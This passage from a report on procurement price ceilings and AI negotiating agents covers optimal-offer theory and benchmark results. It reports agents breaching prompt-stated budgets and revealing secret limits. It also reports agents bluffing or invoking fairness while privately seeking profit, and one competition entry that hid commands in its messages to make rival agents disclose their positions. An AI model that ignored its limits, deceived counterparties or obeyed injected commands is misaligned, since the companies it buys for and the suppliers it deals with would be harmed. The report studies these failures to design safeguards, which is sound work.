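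This kind of limit also moves further above the estimate as the data get worse. If the tool had only the benchmark, with its estimate of 10.90 and error of 0.60, the limit would be 11.67. That is reasonable for an alarm, since a tool that has little data should flag fewer suppliers for overcharging. But it is a bad way to set a spending limit, because it leaves the most room above the estimate on obscure, one-off purchases, where a buyer is least able to spot a mistake.

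### The walk-away price

A maximum set at a percentile of the estimate doesn't account for what the buyer would pay elsewhere if the supplier refused. The second supplier quoted 10.60, but it also buys steel, so suppose its quote is now 11.25. Adding 0.35 a unit for switching gives a walk-away price of 11.60. Paying the current supplier 11.20 would therefore save 0.40 a unit, or 8,000 a year, compared with switching, even though 11.20 is probably more than the bracket should cost.

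A new quote from a third supplier could change this limit the same day, but a better cost model would not. If the buyer has no other supplier, the limit can be far above any sensible estimate of cost, as it presumably was for many of the parts the Pentagon bought from TransDigm.

An agent given only this number could settle at 11.55 and leave the first supplier nearly all the benefit of the deal, so it also needs a target price.

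### The best final offer

Now suppose the buyer will name one price, and the supplier must take it or leave it. Call the walk-away price *v* and the offer *r*. *F(r)* is the probability that the supplier's lowest acceptable price is *r* or less, in which case it accepts. The buyer then gains *v − r*. If the supplier refuses, the buyer pays *v* elsewhere and gains nothing, so the expected gain is:

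(v − r) × F(r)

Raising the offer slightly makes acceptance more likely. The probability rises at the rate *f(r)*, the density of the supplier's lowest price at that point, and each extra acceptance is worth *v − r*. But the buyer also pays more in all the cases where the supplier would have accepted anyway, which have probability *F(r)*. At the best offer the two effects are equal, so (v − r) × f(r) = F(r), which rearranges to:

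r = v − F(r)/f(r)

Suppose the supplier's lowest price is equally likely to be anywhere between 10.20 and 11.40. Then *F(r)* is (r − 10.20)/1.20 and *f(r)* is 1/1.20, so *F(r)/f(r)* is r − 10.20. With *v* at 11.60, the best offer is 10.90, and the supplier accepts it 58% of the time. If the buyer offered 10.91 instead, it would pay an extra 0.01 in 58% of cases, an average cost of 0.0058. The supplier would accept in another 0.83% of cases, each worth about 0.70 to the buyer, so the average gain would also be 0.0058, which confirms that 10.90 is the best offer.

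The theory comes from *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981), which presents it from the seller's side. In Myerson's example, the seller has no use for an object and faces one bidder, whose valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The seller should refuse to sell for less than 50. Half the time the object goes unsold, even though the bidder would have paid something for it, but the seller earns 25 on average, and no other selling procedure earns more.

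*All-receive procurement auctions* (Loertscher, Marx and Rey, 2025) gives the buyer's version of the rule, which is that the buyer should purchase only if a supplier's "virtual cost", its cost plus *F/f*, is no more than *v*. *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* (Bulow and Roberts, 1989) shows that such formulas are equivalent to ordinary marginal revenue and marginal cost. A buyer that raises its offer to attract a more expensive supplier also has to pay more to a cheaper one, because it cannot tell them apart. This extra payment is why winning a supplier whose minimum is 10.90 has a marginal cost of 11.60.

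#### When a breakdown is expensive

So far, a refusal has cost the buyer only the second supplier's higher price. If production also stops while that supplier prepares its tools, the buyer might lose another 0.80 a unit, or 16,000 over the year. Adding the loss per unit, *L*, to the formula gives r = v + L − F(r)/f(r). The best offer rises to 11.30, which the supplier accepts 92% of the time.

| Final offer | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain per unit | Expected gain if a breakdown costs 0.80 |
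|---|---|---|---|
| 10.60 | 33% | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| 10.90 | 58% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 11.20 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 11.30 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 11.40 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A tool that left out the breakdown cost would recommend 10.90 and lose more than half of the possible gain. The walk-away price also rises, to 12.40, because any lower price is better than a stoppage. A purchasing tool could easily miss this, since no supplier's quote includes the cost of an idle factory.

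#### Where the probabilities come from

The range from 10.20 to 11.40 is a guess, and Myerson warns of the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" problem. In this example, the top of the range affects the chance of acceptance but not the best offer, which is halfway between *v* and the bottom of the range. If the bottom is really 10.60, the buyer should offer 11.10, and an offer of 10.90 will succeed only 38% of the time. Without a breakdown cost, this mistake loses a tolerable 0.05 a unit, or 1,000 a year.

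A less obvious mistake is to use the bell curve around the 10.75 estimate as *F*. That curve describes the uncertainty in the tool's estimate of what the supplier *should* charge. The price the supplier would accept also depends on factors such as how full its order book is. With the bell curve, the formula gives an offer of 10.94, hardly different from 10.90, but it puts the chance of acceptance at 81%. The buyer would then expect the supplier to refuse about one time in five, while the original assumptions give about two in five.

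The formula can also mislead when the supplier's lowest price could lie in either of two separate ranges. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the supplier has fixed its steel price in advance and its lowest price is between 10.20 and 10.40. Otherwise, its lowest price is between 11.00 and 11.20. Offering 10.90 would then cost 0.50 more than offering 10.40 without making acceptance more likely. The best offer is 10.40 if a breakdown costs less than 0.80 a unit, and 11.20 if it costs more. A tool should therefore calculate the expected gain at every plausible price instead of stopping at the first solution to the equation.

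### Which maximum to use

| Maximum | Bracket | Use | Response to 11.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit from the estimate's error | 11.03 | a flag for review | ask the supplier to justify it |
| Walk-away price | 11.60 | a private limit in open bargaining | accept if bargaining gets no further |
| Best final offer | 10.90 | one committed offer | refuse and offer 10.90 |

(The table leaves out the breakdown cost.)

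The flag only has to draw a person's attention to the price. Someone who sees that 11.20 is above 11.03 can ask for evidence of the supplier's steel costs, and may still pay 11.20.

In open bargaining, where both sides make several offers, a limit below the walk-away price can block worthwhile deals, and even a limit equal to it does not save all of them. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that when the two sides' possible valuations overlap, each side keeps its valuation private and either can leave, no bargaining procedure can close every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. In one game the paper discusses, each side names a price, and they split the difference if the buyer's is higher. Each side names a price more favorable to itself than its walk-away price, so some worthwhile deals fail. If both walk-away prices could lie anywhere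 between 10.40 and 11.60, the two sides would trade only when the buyer's was at least 0.30 above the supplier's.

The offer of 10.90 is right only if the buyer can commit to not raising it. If the supplier refuses, the buyer infers that the supplier's minimum is between 10.90 and 11.40, and the same formula gives a second offer of 11.25. A supplier that expects this has a reason to refuse the first offer. If its minimum is 10.40, it makes 0.50 a unit by accepting 10.90 but 0.85 by waiting for 11.25.

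*Optimal Selling Strategies* (Riley and Zeckhauser, 1983) showed that a seller who can commit to a single firm price does better than one who haggles. Starting high and sometimes coming down lets the seller charge keen buyers more, but it also encourages buyers to turn down high prices, which loses the seller more than it gains. Riley and Zeckhauser add in a footnote that the ideal, for sellers who can get away with it, is to claim to be inflexible and then give way when a sale would otherwise be lost. Software that negotiates with the same suppliers every year would probably not get away with this for long.

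An officer's power to raise the ceiling protects the buyer when a ceiling of 10.90 is too low, but it also gives a supplier that knows about it a reason to refuse 10.90 when that ceiling is sound. A legal price ceiling, such as those in Japanese public procurement, is more believable because an official cannot simply change it.

The case against haggling assumes that the other side cares only about its average gain. Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser (2001) found in *When to Haggle* that a seller facing a risk-averse buyer can do better by sometimes making a second offer if the buyer rejects the first. For a purchaser, the equivalent of that buyer would be a small supplier that badly needs the order and accepts 10.70 because a second offer might not come.

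### If the supplier learns the maximum

A leaked walk-away price does the most damage. A supplier that asked for 11.20 and then learns that the buyer would pay 11.60 could raise its request to just under 11.60, costing the buyer almost 8,000 a year more than the original request.

If the 11.03 threshold leaks, this supplier will lower its request by 0.17 to avoid a review. But a supplier that had planned to ask for 10.70 can now ask for 11.03 without a review. The threshold was meant to catch unusual prices, but it then becomes the price suppliers usually ask for.

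The buyer announces its final offer of 10.90 but needs to keep the calculation behind it confidential, because a supplier that sees the 11.60 knows how much the buyer would gain from making a second offer.

A supplier can work out a buyer's fixed maximum price by noting which of its requests succeed, and some AI agents reveal their limit in conversation. *Collusive Market Allocations* (Iossa, Loertscher and colleagues, 2020) includes secret reserve prices among a buyer's defences against suppliers that divide up customers between them. That result is theoretical and concerns cartels, and it does not show how much an ordinary buyer gains from secrecy.

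### Choosing the ceiling and the number of suppliers together

Copying an AI agent costs little, so a buyer could negotiate with ten suppliers at once. *Parallelism or Concession* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) examines how this should change the maximum price. Its program, Cano, jointly chooses how many negotiations to run at once and a single maximum price for all of them.

In their model, a platform has already accepted a customer's order and needs one unit of a product by a deadline. There is time for only one round of negotiations, so all of them have to start at once. If *m* agents negotiate under a cap of *b*, the expected profit is:

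(V − b) × S − L × (1 − S) − κ × m − δ × D

*V* is the value of filling the order and *S* is the chance that at least one supplier accepts. *L* is the loss if none does, and κ is the cost of each negotiation. *D* is the expected number of acceptances beyond the one the platform needs, and δ is the cost of getting out of each extra one. If suppliers accept independently, each with probability *q*, then *S* is 1 − (1 − q)^m and *D* is mq − S.

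With a single negotiator, the best cap is V + L − F/f, the same formula that gave 11.30 for the bracket. The cap works like a final offer because the platform pays it in full whenever a supplier accepts, although Xu and Zhu call it a walk-away price.

A buyer who can approach more suppliers can set a lower cap. Suppose the bracket buyer finds a second supplier whose lowest price is equally uncertain, and approaching both costs nothing extra. With the breakdown cost still at 0.80, the best cap falls from 11.30 to 10.96. Each supplier's chance of accepting falls from 92% to 64%, but the chance that at least one accepts is 87%, only slightly below the 92% chance of a deal with one supplier at the higher cap.

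Each additional negotiator helps less than the one before, because it matters only if all the others fail. Cano therefore tries every possible number of negotiators, finds the best cap for each by searching the range of acceptance probabilities, and picks the most profitable combination. It can also recommend cancelling the order. In the proposed system, separate software would enforce the cap, so a language model could suggest a higher price but not send it.

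#### How well it did

Xu and Zhu compared Cano with four simpler rules in 1,944 calculated markets. They varied the number of sellers, the spread of their prices, the value of the order and the three kinds of cost.

| Rule | Share of Cano's gain over cancelling | Markets within 1% of Cano |
|---|---|---|
| One negotiator, best cap | 61% | 29% |
| Every seller at once, best cap | 86% | 63% |
| Cap at the average seller's minimum | 73% | 9% |
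| Cap that each seller accepts 80% of the time | 44% | 4% |

Cano could not do worse than the other rules, because each is a restricted version of the same calculation, so only the size of the gaps is informative. The rule of contacting everyone came within 1% of Cano in most markets.

The gains also depend on how much sellers' minimum prices vary. One negotiator did only slightly worse than Cano when the standard deviation of those prices was 5% of the average, but far worse when it was 45%. The figure for the bracket is about 3%, which is lower than any value tested. A buyer of standard metal parts can therefore expect a much smaller gain than the average results suggest.

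Bracket makers also all buy steel, so when steel is expensive, they are all likely to refuse low offers. This breaks the assumption that sellers accept or refuse independently. In one market with 20 sellers, Xu and Zhu made the sellers' minimum prices strongly correlated, at 0.7. Cano's plan, which used 14 negotiators and a low cap, was predicted to make a profit of 0.519 times the average minimum price, but made only 0.042. A version that accounted for the correlation used 4 negotiators and a higher cap, and made 0.169.

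Learning the acceptance probabilities was less of a problem in the simulations. The average loss compared with perfect knowledge was 0.069 with records of 25 past sellers and 0.003 with records of 1,000. But the simulated records contained each seller's true minimum price. Real records show only whether a supplier accepted an offer, so a company would need far more data to do as well.

The plan is also hard on suppliers. In a simulation of a million orders from the same market without correlation, at least two sellers accepted in 65% of cases. On average, 1.2 sellers per order agreed to a deal and then lost it. In the model, the platform pays a small fee for each of these sellers, but the model cannot account for suppliers who refuse to negotiate next time because they lost a deal.

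Xu and Zhu did not run a language model, so their results don't show whether AI agents would bargain well or obey the cap. Most buyers of brackets have time to try again cheaply after a failure. Xu and Zhu point out that in that case, approaching sellers one after another would do at least as well as approaching them together.

Another reason for caution is that in an ordinary auction, according to Loertscher and colleagues, the buyer's best reserve price does not depend on the number of suppliers. Competition between bidders pushes the price down without a lower reserve. Cano's suppliers do not compete on price, because each one faces the same cap and the platform pays that cap in full. A buyer that can use competing quotes to bargain has less reason to lower its ceiling as it adds suppliers.

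### Converting payment, delivery and quality into price

If the maximum covers only price, the tool treats two offers at 10.70 as equal, even if one supplier delivers late and wants to be paid a month sooner. To compare them, the tool has to put a price on each difference.

Payment terms are the easiest. At interest of 0.8% a month, paying 10.70 one month earlier costs the buyer 0.09. For delivery, the tool multiplies the chance of a late shipment by its cost. If the buyer receives 24 shipments a year and each late one costs 3,000, a supplier that is late 5% of the time costs 3,600 a year, or 0.18 a unit. Quality works the same way. If each faulty bracket costs 15 to find and replace, a fault rate of 1% adds 0.15.

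| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 10.70 | 10.85 |
| Payment after | 30 days (+0.09) | 60 days (0) |
| Late shipments | 5% (+0.18) | 1% (+0.04) |
| Faulty brackets | 1% (+0.15) | 0.2% (+0.03) |
| Comparable price | 11.12 | 10.92 |

With a price-only ceiling of 10.80, the buyer would accept A and reject B, although B is 0.20 cheaper when all costs are included. That choice would lose the buyer 4,000 a year, even though it would be recorded as a saving.

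The conversion can also reveal trades that benefit both sides. Suppose the supplier borrows at 1.5% a month. Being paid a month earlier is worth 0.16 a unit to the supplier and costs the buyer only 0.09, so both gain if the buyer pays a month early in exchange for a price cut of 0.12 a unit. An agent that seeks only a low price has no reason to propose this, and one that always demands longer payment terms would make both sides worse off.

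Companies now sell tools to do these conversions. Beroe (2026), which sells negotiation software, says its tool uses a series of questions to turn every relevant difference between suppliers into a bonus or penalty in 15 to 20 minutes. It claims that teams using the tool save 15% on average, compared with 6% to 9% in price-only negotiations. Beroe does not explain in its announcement how it measured these savings, and the two figures may not be comparable. If the 15% includes the value of better delivery or quality, it depends partly on the penalties that the buyer chose.

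Some requirements should not be traded for a lower price. A buyer should not accept a weaker bracket to save 0.30 if it will hold something heavy above people's heads. Cano, for instance, considers only sellers that have already passed quality and delivery checks. A straight-line penalty can also be wrong, since a shipment one day late may cost nothing while one ten days late stops the factory.

Quality is hardest to handle when the buyer cannot measure it before paying. In *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023) study markets where the suppliers with the lowest costs also do the worst work. They propose an auction with a floor price as well as a reserve price. The UK's review of bids far below the should-cost estimate has a similar purpose to the floor price. In *Optimal Procurement Design*, Zhang (2025) looks at goods whose quality the buyer learns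 only long after the purchase, and finds that the best auction allows bids only within certain intervals. According to Zhang, Manelli and Vincent showed in 1995 that buyers in such cases may do better to skip the auction and make take-it-or-leave-it offers to one supplier after another.

This complicates the final offer of 10.90, because the formula uses the same value for the bracket whoever makes it. Lowering the offer from 11.30 to 10.90 removes the suppliers with the highest minimum prices. If those suppliers are the ones that use proper steel and check their welds, the average bracket gets worse as the price falls. The tool would record the lower price straight away, but the faults might take a year to appear.

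## Can an AI agent bargain well and stay under the maximum?

Suppose the bracket buyer chooses open bargaining and has an AI agent do it. The agent gets a target of 10.30 and a private limit of 11.60, the walk-away price. The supplier is asking for 11.20, so the agent could accept immediately and stay under its limit. In laboratory tests, the better models rarely agree to terms that their instructions forbid. They more commonly fail by agreeing to a price that is within the limit but higher than the lowest price the supplier would have accepted, which is harder to notice.

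### How an agent takes its turn

Suppose the supplier replies that it could do 11.05 if the buyer pays within 30 days. The agent must first turn this sentence into figures: 11.05 a unit, 20,000 units, payment within 30 days. It can make mistakes even here. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, entered the price of one unit as the payment for the whole order.

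The agent then updates its estimate of the supplier's lowest price, which could have been anywhere between 10.20 and 11.40 before the reply. A supplier that offers 11.05 will presumably accept 11.05, so the range shrinks to 10.20–11.05 and its midpoint falls from 10.80 to about 10.63. A program can do this arithmetic explicitly, while a language model may only generate a comment that the supplier seems flexible.

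Next, the agent chooses a counter-offer, perhaps 10.50, and writes a message giving a reason for it. Some products use separate components for these jobs. The developer of Nego-Wiz, a tool for corporate price negotiation, describes its design in *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection of AI projects from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. One component compares the live conversation with records of the other company's past behaviour and picks a cooperative, competitive or neutral persona. A second writes the reply in that persona.

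After each reply, the agent also has to decide whether to accept, continue or stop. Agents don't always stop when they should. In the experiments in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025), some buyer agents kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the 30-round cap ended the talks.

### A limit in the prompt or a limit in code

The easiest way to impose a maximum is to write it in the prompt, the text that gives the agent its instructions. The model reads "pay no more than 11.60" the same way it reads the supplier's messages, and nothing forces it to obey.

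Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured how often models exceeded their budgets when buying. Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, bought and sold cars, electronics and houses, and each buyer's prompt included an instruction to reject any deal above its budget. The breach rate ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model. OpenAI's o3, which bargained best overall, had a rate of 2.73%.

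The budgets ran from 20% above the list price to 20% below the seller's cost. No model breached a budget at or above the list price, so the breach rates must have been higher than the overall rates for budgets below it, where the limit mattered. Another language model decided whether the two sides had a deal and at what price, so some of the recorded breaches may be its mistakes.

A limit in code, as in Xu and Zhu's proposed system, works even if the model fails to follow its instructions. A separate program blocks any price above 11.60, even if a supplier persuades the model to accept it.

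The best-documented example protects the seller's minimum price rather than the buyer's maximum. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace where a language model runs online shops for a year and buys its stock from 576 suppliers. If language models had played the suppliers unaided, a persuasive buyer could have talked them below their minimum prices. Fixed rules therefore decide every price, every concession and whether to accept, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. If it misstates a price, the system still refuses any acceptance that differs from the rules' current quote by more than 0.005 yuan.

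One of these suppliers, Ridge Express, opens at 149.81 yuan for an item with a market price of 199.75 yuan. Whatever the buyer argues, it will not go below its hidden minimum of 101.27 yuan.

A bracket buyer could use the same design in reverse. In the strict version, code chooses every price and the model only writes the messages. In a looser version, the model chooses the prices and code rejects any above 11.60. The looser version can respond to an unexpected proposal, such as a two-year contract, while the strict version would need a rule for it in advance.

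In both versions, the text is a weak point. If the price in the form is 11.50 but the agent promises 11.80 in the accompanying message "to close this today", the supplier may reasonably believe it has an offer of 11.80. The buyer needs either a check on the text or an agreement that only the form is binding. *E-Commerce Bench* deliberately includes one gap of this kind, which lets an agent join a supplier's membership scheme for 1,000 yuan by saying so in a message. The models in the test paid such fees to fraudulent suppliers only three times.

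### Nine models against a theoretical benchmark

Liang and Xu tested agents on a harder problem, with no stated price limit. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Each agent's prompt contains the profit formulas and an instruction not to accept a loss.

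The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy and each side revises its beliefs logically after every offer. If the buyer makes the first offer, the two sides should agree in round one. If the seller starts, a high-demand buyer should accept at once, while a low-demand buyer should make a counter-offer that leads to agreement in round two. Negotiations that the seller starts should therefore average 1.5 rounds, and the average over both starting orders is 1.25.

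The experiment comprised 9,840 negotiations. The results below come from the 2,160 in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| Models | Agreement | Rounds | Share of possible value | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
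| Baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 6.5% |
| Benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | – |

The agents nearly always reached a deal and wasted little of the value available, but they took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark. Under the prompts, profits counted for less with each round. With a patience of 0.9, for instance, a profit agreed in round three counts for 81% of the same profit in round one. After this deduction, the agents obtained 66.2% of the possible value, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. Liang and Xu treat the deduction as a stress test, because a real round between two agents takes seconds. Two extra rounds would barely delay the bracket buyer unless a person had to approve each offer.

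#### Contracts that lose money

Of the 138 loss-making contracts, 134 involved a baseline model. In nearly four out of five, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

That mistake is easy to make. For example, a low-demand buyer that pays 2,300 for 40 units loses about 140 on average, but the deal looks profitable if it multiplies 40 by the retail price of 60 and gets 2,400. Demand varies around 40, with a standard deviation of 10, so the buyer has unsold goods about half the time and can't sell more than 40 units the rest of the time. Its average sales are therefore about 36 units, worth 2,160.

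GPT-4o-mini had the lowest breach rate in the tests by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, where it had to compare one price with another. But as a buyer in Liang and Xu's game, it accepted a loss in 33.9% of its deals. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a model obeys a limit much better when the limit is a number it doesn't have to calculate. A buyer who wants an agent to weigh payment terms and late deliveries should have code convert them into a comparable price first.

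Almost all the contracts that lost money for one side came from the two baseline models without step-by-step reasoning. They made up 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's contracts and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which does reason in steps. But the first two were also the oldest models in the test, so their age may partly explain the difference.

The 0.0% rate for flagships is encouraging, but finding no such errors in 720 deals is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%. In separate negotiations between flagships from different companies, Qwen3-Max accepted three loss-making contracts in 480 deals as a seller.

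Liang and Xu deliberately left out the controls a company would normally add, including approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off. The 19.2% therefore measures how often a weak model needs those controls, not how many bad contracts a company with a working profit check would sign.

#### Who gets the better deal

When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's share of the value averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. It reached 91% with Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, which by this measure seems the best choice for a buyer.

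Qwen3-Max scored high as a buyer against itself largely because it is a weak seller, keeping only 27% in that role. When it bought from the OpenAI and Google flagships, its share fell to about 60%, below the 67% that Gemini-3-Pro averaged as a buyer. A vendor that tests its purchasing agent only against a copy of the same agent could easily misjudge how well it bargains.

For each pair of flagships, swapping which one bought and which one sold changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. If the bracket supplier's minimum is 10.40 and the buyer's limit is 11.60, the two sides are dividing 24,000 a year, so a change of that size would be worth between 1,700 and 4,300. (This is only a rough guide, as buying brackets is not the same game.)

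When two models from the same company bargained, the stronger one did better as both buyer and seller. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the value when it bought from GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got 35% when it bought from GPT-5.2. Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found that stronger models bargained better, but that the seller's model made more difference than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model shifted the average discount by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model shifted it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. The bracket buyer may therefore have little control over the more important choice, which is the seller's model.

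#### Telling an agent to be patient

Each agent in Liang and Xu's experiment knew how patient both sides were. In theory, the side that can better afford to wait should get most of the value. The agents followed this rule only partly. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, the buyer's theoretical share was 13%, but it got 40%. With the roles reversed, its theoretical share was 91%, but it got 71%.

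Patience was still the strongest influence on how the two sides divided the value. Patience, model tier, type of buyer and starting order together explained only about 15% of the variation, and patience accounted for 90% of that share. A buyer who sets the patience level therefore cannot predict the result of a single negotiation.

The patience stated in the prompt can differ from the buyer's real cost of waiting, so Liang and Xu tested whether a false figure would help. They held the other side's patience at 0.9 and tried 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the model's own. When waiting cost little, all nine models did best on average as sellers with the true figure. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a figure that understated their patience, although patience should help under the simplest bargaining theory.

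A purchasing team should test this before using it. The measured gains come from picking the best of three settings after seeing the results, so they would probably be smaller in new negotiations. The other agent also read the false figure as a fact in its prompt, whereas a real supplier would have to guess the buyer's patience from the buyer's behaviour.

### How much the instructions matter

Liang and Xu compared nine models using much the same prompt, whereas *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) compared different prompts on one model, GPT-4o-mini. In a competition, 253 people wrote instructions for the model, and the resulting agents played about 120,000 negotiations over purchases, leases and jobs. These figures come from the first version of the paper. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the paper's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*,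 and Liang and Xu report that the published version covers 182,812 negotiations.

In the first version, agents with friendly instructions reached agreement more often but got less from the deals they made than other agents did, while agents with assertive instructions got more. For the bracket buyer, the better style depends on how serious it would be to end without a deal. If that would stop production, a friendly agent that almost always gets a deal may be worth a slightly higher price. But the participants chose their own styles, and people who wrote friendly prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways.

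The best all-round agent had instructions to prepare before bargaining. It worked out its goals, acceptable prices and walk-away point, considered what the other side might want, and then chose a strategy. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) also kept the model fixed and varied the people who instructed it. According to Liang and Xu's summary, the results reflected and even amplified the differences between those people. A company that gives the same agent to fifty buyers should therefore not expect similar results from all of them, and a standard prompt may help more than a slightly better model.

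Liang and Xu also describe Project Deal, in which agents built on Anthropic's Claude models traded real belongings for the company's employees, with no person involved in the bargaining. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. This agrees with Liang and Xu's own result for OpenAI's models, but all the agents in Project Deal were versions of Claude, so it did not test how they would do against another company's models.

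### Compared with human negotiators

Studies that compare agents with people disagree. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used cases from a negotiation course for business students and found that GPT-5 did as well as the students or better. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four models with human negotiators, is much less favourable to the models. The humans adapted to the situation and worked out the other side's position, while the models stuck to prices at one end of the possible range, whatever their bargaining power. Newer models did no better than older ones, which conflicts with the results of Liang and Xu and those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues. The studies used different models and tasks, so their results may not be comparable.

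*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical programs in the same trading games. People and language models earned similar amounts. The programs earned the most, by making aggressive proposals that the others often rejected. This somewhat supports the strict design, in which code chooses the bracket's price and the model explains it.

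### Leaked limits, first offers and false statements

Zhu, Sun and colleagues told their buyer agents not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. The seller then aimed for that figure, and some buyers ended up paying more than the list price without objecting. The more advanced models in the test, including o3 and those from DeepSeek, did not overpay in this way.

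A supplier can also attack an agent. The entry that claimed the most value in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues hid commands in its messages that made other agents disclose their positions. Its ratings from the other agents were in the bottom 4%. Its author worked for a company that provides AI negotiation to large corporations, so firms in this business already know about the technique. The safest defence is to keep the limit out of the prompt. A program can store the 11.60 limit and check each price the model proposes, returning only whether that price is allowed.

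Even a limit that stays secret can weaken an agent's bargaining. In tests by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller than those of buyers with small budgets. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can only make a permitted deal at a discount. But the agents had instructions to get the lowest possible price, whatever their budget.

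Newer models have a milder form of the same problem. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a buyer that accepts a supplier's opening quote pays a price about halfway between the market price and the supplier's minimum. In their deals with honest suppliers, the 18 models got between 60% and 81% of the way from the market price down to the minimum. For the Ridge Express item, that range would mean paying from about 141 yuan down to about 120. The three best bargainers never accepted an opening quote.

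Most of the models did not get better with practice. When they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 overpaid compared with their best earlier price, and by more than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview improved most clearly, but it was made by the Alibaba team that built the test, so an independent repeat would be useful. A purchasing system could avoid the problem by looking up the last price and giving it to the agent, rather than relying on the agent's memory.

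*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise finds that cognitive biases persist in leading models when they bargain, despite their greater abilities.

#### False statements

Liang and Xu asked each agent for private reasoning along with its message, which made some bluffs visible. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand buyers in about 14% of their turns on average, to avoid paying more. Equilibrium theory predicts this kind of bluff. Some agents appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about their own profit. A language model classified these statements, so the exact rates are uncertain. *LLM Rationalis?* also reports occasional deceptive tactics.

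If a real buyer's agent invents a rival quote of 10.40, it could damage a supplier relationship that is worth more than the discount. The company can reduce this risk by allowing the agent to cite only quotes in the company's records.

#### Persuasive and dishonest suppliers

About a quarter of the suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* are fraudulent. Some charge inflated prices and support them with false urgency or promises of later discounts. Others agree to a normal price and then send defective goods or only part of the order. The share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers ranged from 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20% for Qwen3.5-Plus. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money of any model, but 18% of its spending went to fraudulent suppliers.

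A price limit gives little protection here because the inflated prices are still within the range an honest supplier might quote, and suppliers that deliver less than the full order charge ordinary prices. If a supplier charges 10.70 per bracket for the full order but delivers only 65% of it, the buyer pays 16.46 for each bracket it receives.

### What a coded price check catches

| Failure | Does a limit of 11.60 in code stop it? | What else could help |
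|---|---|---|
| The agent agrees to 11.80 | Yes | – |
| It confuses the unit price with the total | Only if the code also checks quantity and total | a standard order form |
| It accepts 11.20 when the supplier would take 10.60 | No | comparison with the target and the estimate |
| It reveals the limit | No | keeping the limit out of the prompt |
| It bargains endlessly or refuses a good price | No | a cap on rounds and a review of failed talks |
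| It promises a fee or a longer contract in a message | No | making only the order form binding |
| It makes a false claim | No | restricting it to facts on record |
| The supplier delivers too little or poor quality | No | checks on suppliers and deliveries |

A coded limit is still worth having because it is cheap and prevents the worst accidents, such as a misplaced decimal point. But it may save less money than buyers expect. In an invented example, an agent exceeds its limit by 0.20 a unit in 3% of negotiations and agrees to pay 0.40 a unit too much, though within the limit, in half of all negotiations. For 20,000 brackets a year, the coded limit would save an average of 120 by preventing the breaches, but the poor deals would still cost an average of 4,000.

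Lowering the limit would stop more of the poor deals but also block some worthwhile ones. A compromise is to use two limits. The prompt could give the agent 10.90, which should make it bargain harder, while the code enforces 11.60. If the supplier refuses to go below 11.05, the agent passes the offer to a person instead of accepting it or walking away.

None of these experiments tested that arrangement. The results of Zhu, Sun and colleagues suggest that a lower limit in the prompt would lead to more breaches and more deadlocks. The code would catch the breaches but not the deadlocks, so the buyer would also need a cap on the number of rounds and an officer with the time and authority to decide whether 11.05 is acceptable.

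## What have companies gained from automated supplier negotiation?

Walmart, Maersk and a few other companies have let software bargain with real suppliers, and their reported savings mostly fall between 1.5% and 10%. Nearly all of these figures come from the companies or firms that sell the software. The figures are also based on different comparisons, so a 7% saving at one company may be worth less than a 3% saving at another.

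### The pilot at Walmart Canada

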